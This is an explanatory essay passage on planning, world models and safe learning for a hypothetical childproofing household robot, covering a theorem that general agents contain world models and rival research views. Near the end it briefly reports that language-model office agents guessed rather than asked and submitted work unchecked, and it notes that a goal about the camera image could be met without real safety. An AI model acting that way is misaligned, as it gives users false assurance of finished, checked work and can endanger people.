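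The assumption that errors are independent also matters. If all the errors occur in the 1 per cent of kitchens where the robot misunderstands the layout, each step still succeeds 99 per cent of the time on average, and so does the whole job.

Computer agents also seem to do better on long tasks than the simple calculation implies. If GPT-5 had a constant risk of a fatal error per minute, its 50 per cent success rate on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply a rate of about 9 per cent on eight-hour tasks. The curve that fits METR's published horizons gives 26 per cent. Error correction could explain part of the difference, but so could variety among the tasks, because some long tasks are easy for an agent.

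### Finding subgoals beyond the planning horizon

The robot cannot plan the whole job as a sequence of small movements. With ten choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. If the robot knew three useful intermediate states, it could search four stretches of five steps, or only 4 × 10⁵ sequences. This reduction depends on having the right intermediate states. In the study of robot arms by Alrasheed and colleagues, even planning with an exact simulator worked poorly when the targets were too far away.

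A robot can find subgoals by working backward from unmet conditions, as the General Problem Solver did. If the cupboard needs a latch and fitting one requires a screwdriver, then getting the screwdriver from the garage becomes a subgoal. To plan this way, the robot would have to learn what each action requires or get that information from text. A language model can list the requirements for a familiar job, but the robot must still determine whether it can meet each one in this kitchen.

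Subgoals can also interfere with one another. If the robot latches a cupboard before putting the bleach inside, it has to undo the latch. Planning researchers call subgoals *serialisable* if they can all be achieved in some order without undoing earlier ones.

Other subgoals help with several things at once, as when a single trip to fetch the screwdriver is enough for every latch. Bylander showed that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard even when every action has one positive precondition and one positive effect, because choosing the smallest set of shared subgoals is difficult. A robot can usually avoid this difficulty by accepting a longer plan, such as one with an extra trip to the garage.

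### Learning where mistakes are costly

AlphaZero could learn by losing millions of practice games because those losses used only computing time, but a robot can't learn which objects are dangerous by letting a child handle them.

Serious accidents are also rare, so showing that a method is safe takes a lot of evidence. It would take about 3,000 independent trials without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that a childproofing method leads to an accident in fewer than one home in a thousand (0.999^2,995 ≈ 0.05). If a single accident occurred, more trials would be needed.

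Dreamer 4 learned from recordings instead of practising in the game, and a robot can also practise in simulation. Both methods avoid real accidents, but recordings contain few accidents, and a robot can learn about them from a simulator only if the simulator models them accurately. The robot can also first try actions that can be undone. It might move a chair before it drills into a cabinet, and ask the parent before doing anything permanent. To do this, it needs a world model that can predict which actions can be undone.

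### A theorem about general agents

BBF plays Atari without simulating what its actions will lead to, which raises the question of whether a general household robot could do the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain conditions it could not avoid learning a model of its world. The conditions are:

- The world has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
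- The probability that an action leads from one state to another depends only on the current state and the action, and does not change over time.
- Every state can be reached from every other state.
- The agent observes the whole state, and always chooses the same action for the same history and goal.
- The agent accepts goals made up of as many as n subgoals in a fixed order, including either-or combinations. For each goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

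Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. Someone who gives the agent different goals and observes its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of this probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The complete set of such estimates is a world model. If P is 0.2, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06. This error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals (larger n) or fails less often (smaller δ).

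### How choices reveal the model

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a stiff latch catches on 70 per cent of pushes, and the robot has to push it ten times. The robot meets its goal if it first raises its arm and the latch then catches at most r times, or if it first lowers its arm and the latch then catches more than r times.

The probability of at most six catches is 35 per cent, so with r = 6 a competent robot lowers its arm. The probability of at most seven is 62 per cent, so with r = 7 it raises its arm. An observer who sees the robot's choice change at r = 7 can conclude that the latch catches in roughly 64 to 74 per cent of pushes. The observer needs only the robot's first action for each value of r, so nobody has to push the latch. Using more pushes per goal narrows the range. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, which widens it.

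The same argument does not work for agents that only need to get the next step right. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices can reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it performs its task perfectly, so the need for a model comes from goals with several steps.

In a test in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. This is encouraging, but a real environment such as a kitchen has far more than 20 states.

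### What the theorem does not show

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model. It does not show that the agent uses this information to plan or has a separate component that simulates the world. It also does not show that any existing system is general enough to meet the conditions.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that real agents are competent only in parts of their world. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any fixed standard of success, there is a goal long enough that the agent falls below it. This is probably because errors compound, since a long goal can require the agent to repeat its weakest step many times. The result does not contradict the theorem, which applies to goals up to a fixed length.

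Their alternative tests one transition at a time. A robot might model latches accurately and breaking glass poorly, but that error matters only for plans that involve glass. The test compares the robot's estimate of a transition's probability with the true probability, so it can confirm a model only where someone already knows that probability.

The kitchen also fails to meet the theorem's original conditions. The theorem requires that the agent observe everything and that every state be reachable from every other, but the robot can't see into closed cupboards, and a child who has drunk bleach cannot be returned to the earlier state. Cifuentes extended the result to agents that choose at random and cannot observe everything, provided that δ is below one half. But the extension relies on goals about the true state of the world and sets no time limit, so the best agent in the proof can wander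 at random until it reaches the right place. The result no longer holds if the goals concern only what the agent observes. For example, a robot told to make its camera image look safe would not need to know what is in the cupboards.

Even an agent that meets every condition may have a poor model of rare events. The bound limits the absolute error, so the agent could judge a one-in-a-thousand event to be impossible, or ten times as likely as it is. In a kitchen, rare events may matter most. The theorem also covers only new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge, including which of two things that change together causes the other. A robot that thinks cupboards without latches are harmless lacks this knowledge.

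They conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. This seems right for agents that meet a high standard across many long goals. Researchers disagree most about how an agent should acquire the model, and this conclusion does not resolve that question.

### LeCun and learned world models

In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, Yann LeCun calls for systems that learn world models from sensory input, remember consistently, and plan toward an objective, possibly at several levels of detail. LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Brown University (2026) reports that the company has raised over $1 billion.

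Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes a proposal that models predict in an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details, as V-JEPA 2 does. An agent can then search through imagined actions when given a goal, so a parent could change a robot's goal without retraining it.

LeCun also argues that video offers plenty of data. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports his estimate that a child's visual cortex receives about 10¹⁴ bytes in four years, roughly as much as all the public text on the internet. But successive images are highly repetitive, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a child or a machine can learn from them.

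The main objection to this approach is that planning requires more than prediction. V-JEPA 2-AC, which follows the approach, needed people to supply subgoals, and better predictions alone did not remove that need in later tests. LeCun acknowledges this problem by calling for planning at several levels, but the robot-arm experiments do not show how a system could set its own subgoals.

A language-model agent with no separately trained world model would be evidence against LeCun's position if it could reliably childproof unfamiliar kitchens through a robot's cameras and arms. Under the theorem, such an agent might still contain a world model. If it did, prediction would be necessary, as LeCun argues, but would not require a different kind of system.

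### Silver and Sutton and learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience rather than human-generated data. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects their essay to a 2019 essay in which Sutton argued that methods able to use more computing power eventually overtake those built on human knowledge.

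AlphaZero is the best evidence for advocates of learning from experience, since it became stronger than earlier champion programs without any human games to imitate. AlphaProof similarly learned from proofs it found itself. In a home, a robot that keeps learning could discover that a particular child can open a particular latch, a fact that no text or earlier video would contain. Richens and colleagues also expect that agents will need to learn some things while they operate, where nobody can model the world fully in advance.

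But both programs could practise millions of times at almost no risk, with an exact signal of success. In a kitchen, feedback is slow, the most important failures are unacceptable even during practice, and a reward such as "no accident today" gives hardly any information when accidents are rare. Practising in a simulator avoids the danger but brings back the problem of building an accurate world model. Silver and Sutton's approach therefore seems better suited to opening drawers and fitting latches than to learning what injures a child.

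If robots that kept learning after installation did no better in new homes than otherwise identical robots that stopped learning when they left the factory, that would count against arguments for continued learning. The comparison would need to last long enough for experience to accumulate, and both groups would need the same computing power.

### The case for language-model agents

Others expect that more training and better tools will enable language-model agents to plan from arbitrary real-world input. Many investors appear to agree, since LeCun complains that the industry has bet hundreds of billions of dollars on language models reaching human-level intelligence.

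Part of the case for planning with a language model is that parents, doctors and safety agencies have written at length about childproofing, so the model can name hazards and subgoals that a robot trained only on video would have to discover. The model can also take in camera images, ask the parent questions and pass movements to a separate control program.

Later results have also contradicted predictions about the limits of these models. Agents now complete many software tasks that take an expert hours, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own models of unfamiliar games, although Zidan and colleagues describe language models as struggling with long-horizon planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* treats language models as implicit world models. The theorem is compatible with this view because it does not depend on how an agent was trained.

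The main objection is that most of this success comes from settings where the system receives the state as text or a small grid, and where mistakes do little harm. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in an Associated Press article published by ABC News that picking up a coffee mug involves geometry, motion and physical contact, which he considers much more complex than predicting the next word. Text describes all three only roughly. The agents that did office work also tended to guess when they should have asked and to submit work without checking it, and both would be dangerous in a kitchen.

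If several more generations of language models improved at software and puzzles but not at long physical tasks in unfamiliar homes, that would be strong evidence against this view. A person operating the robots remotely would have to be able to do the same tasks, because otherwise the hardware might be causing the failures.
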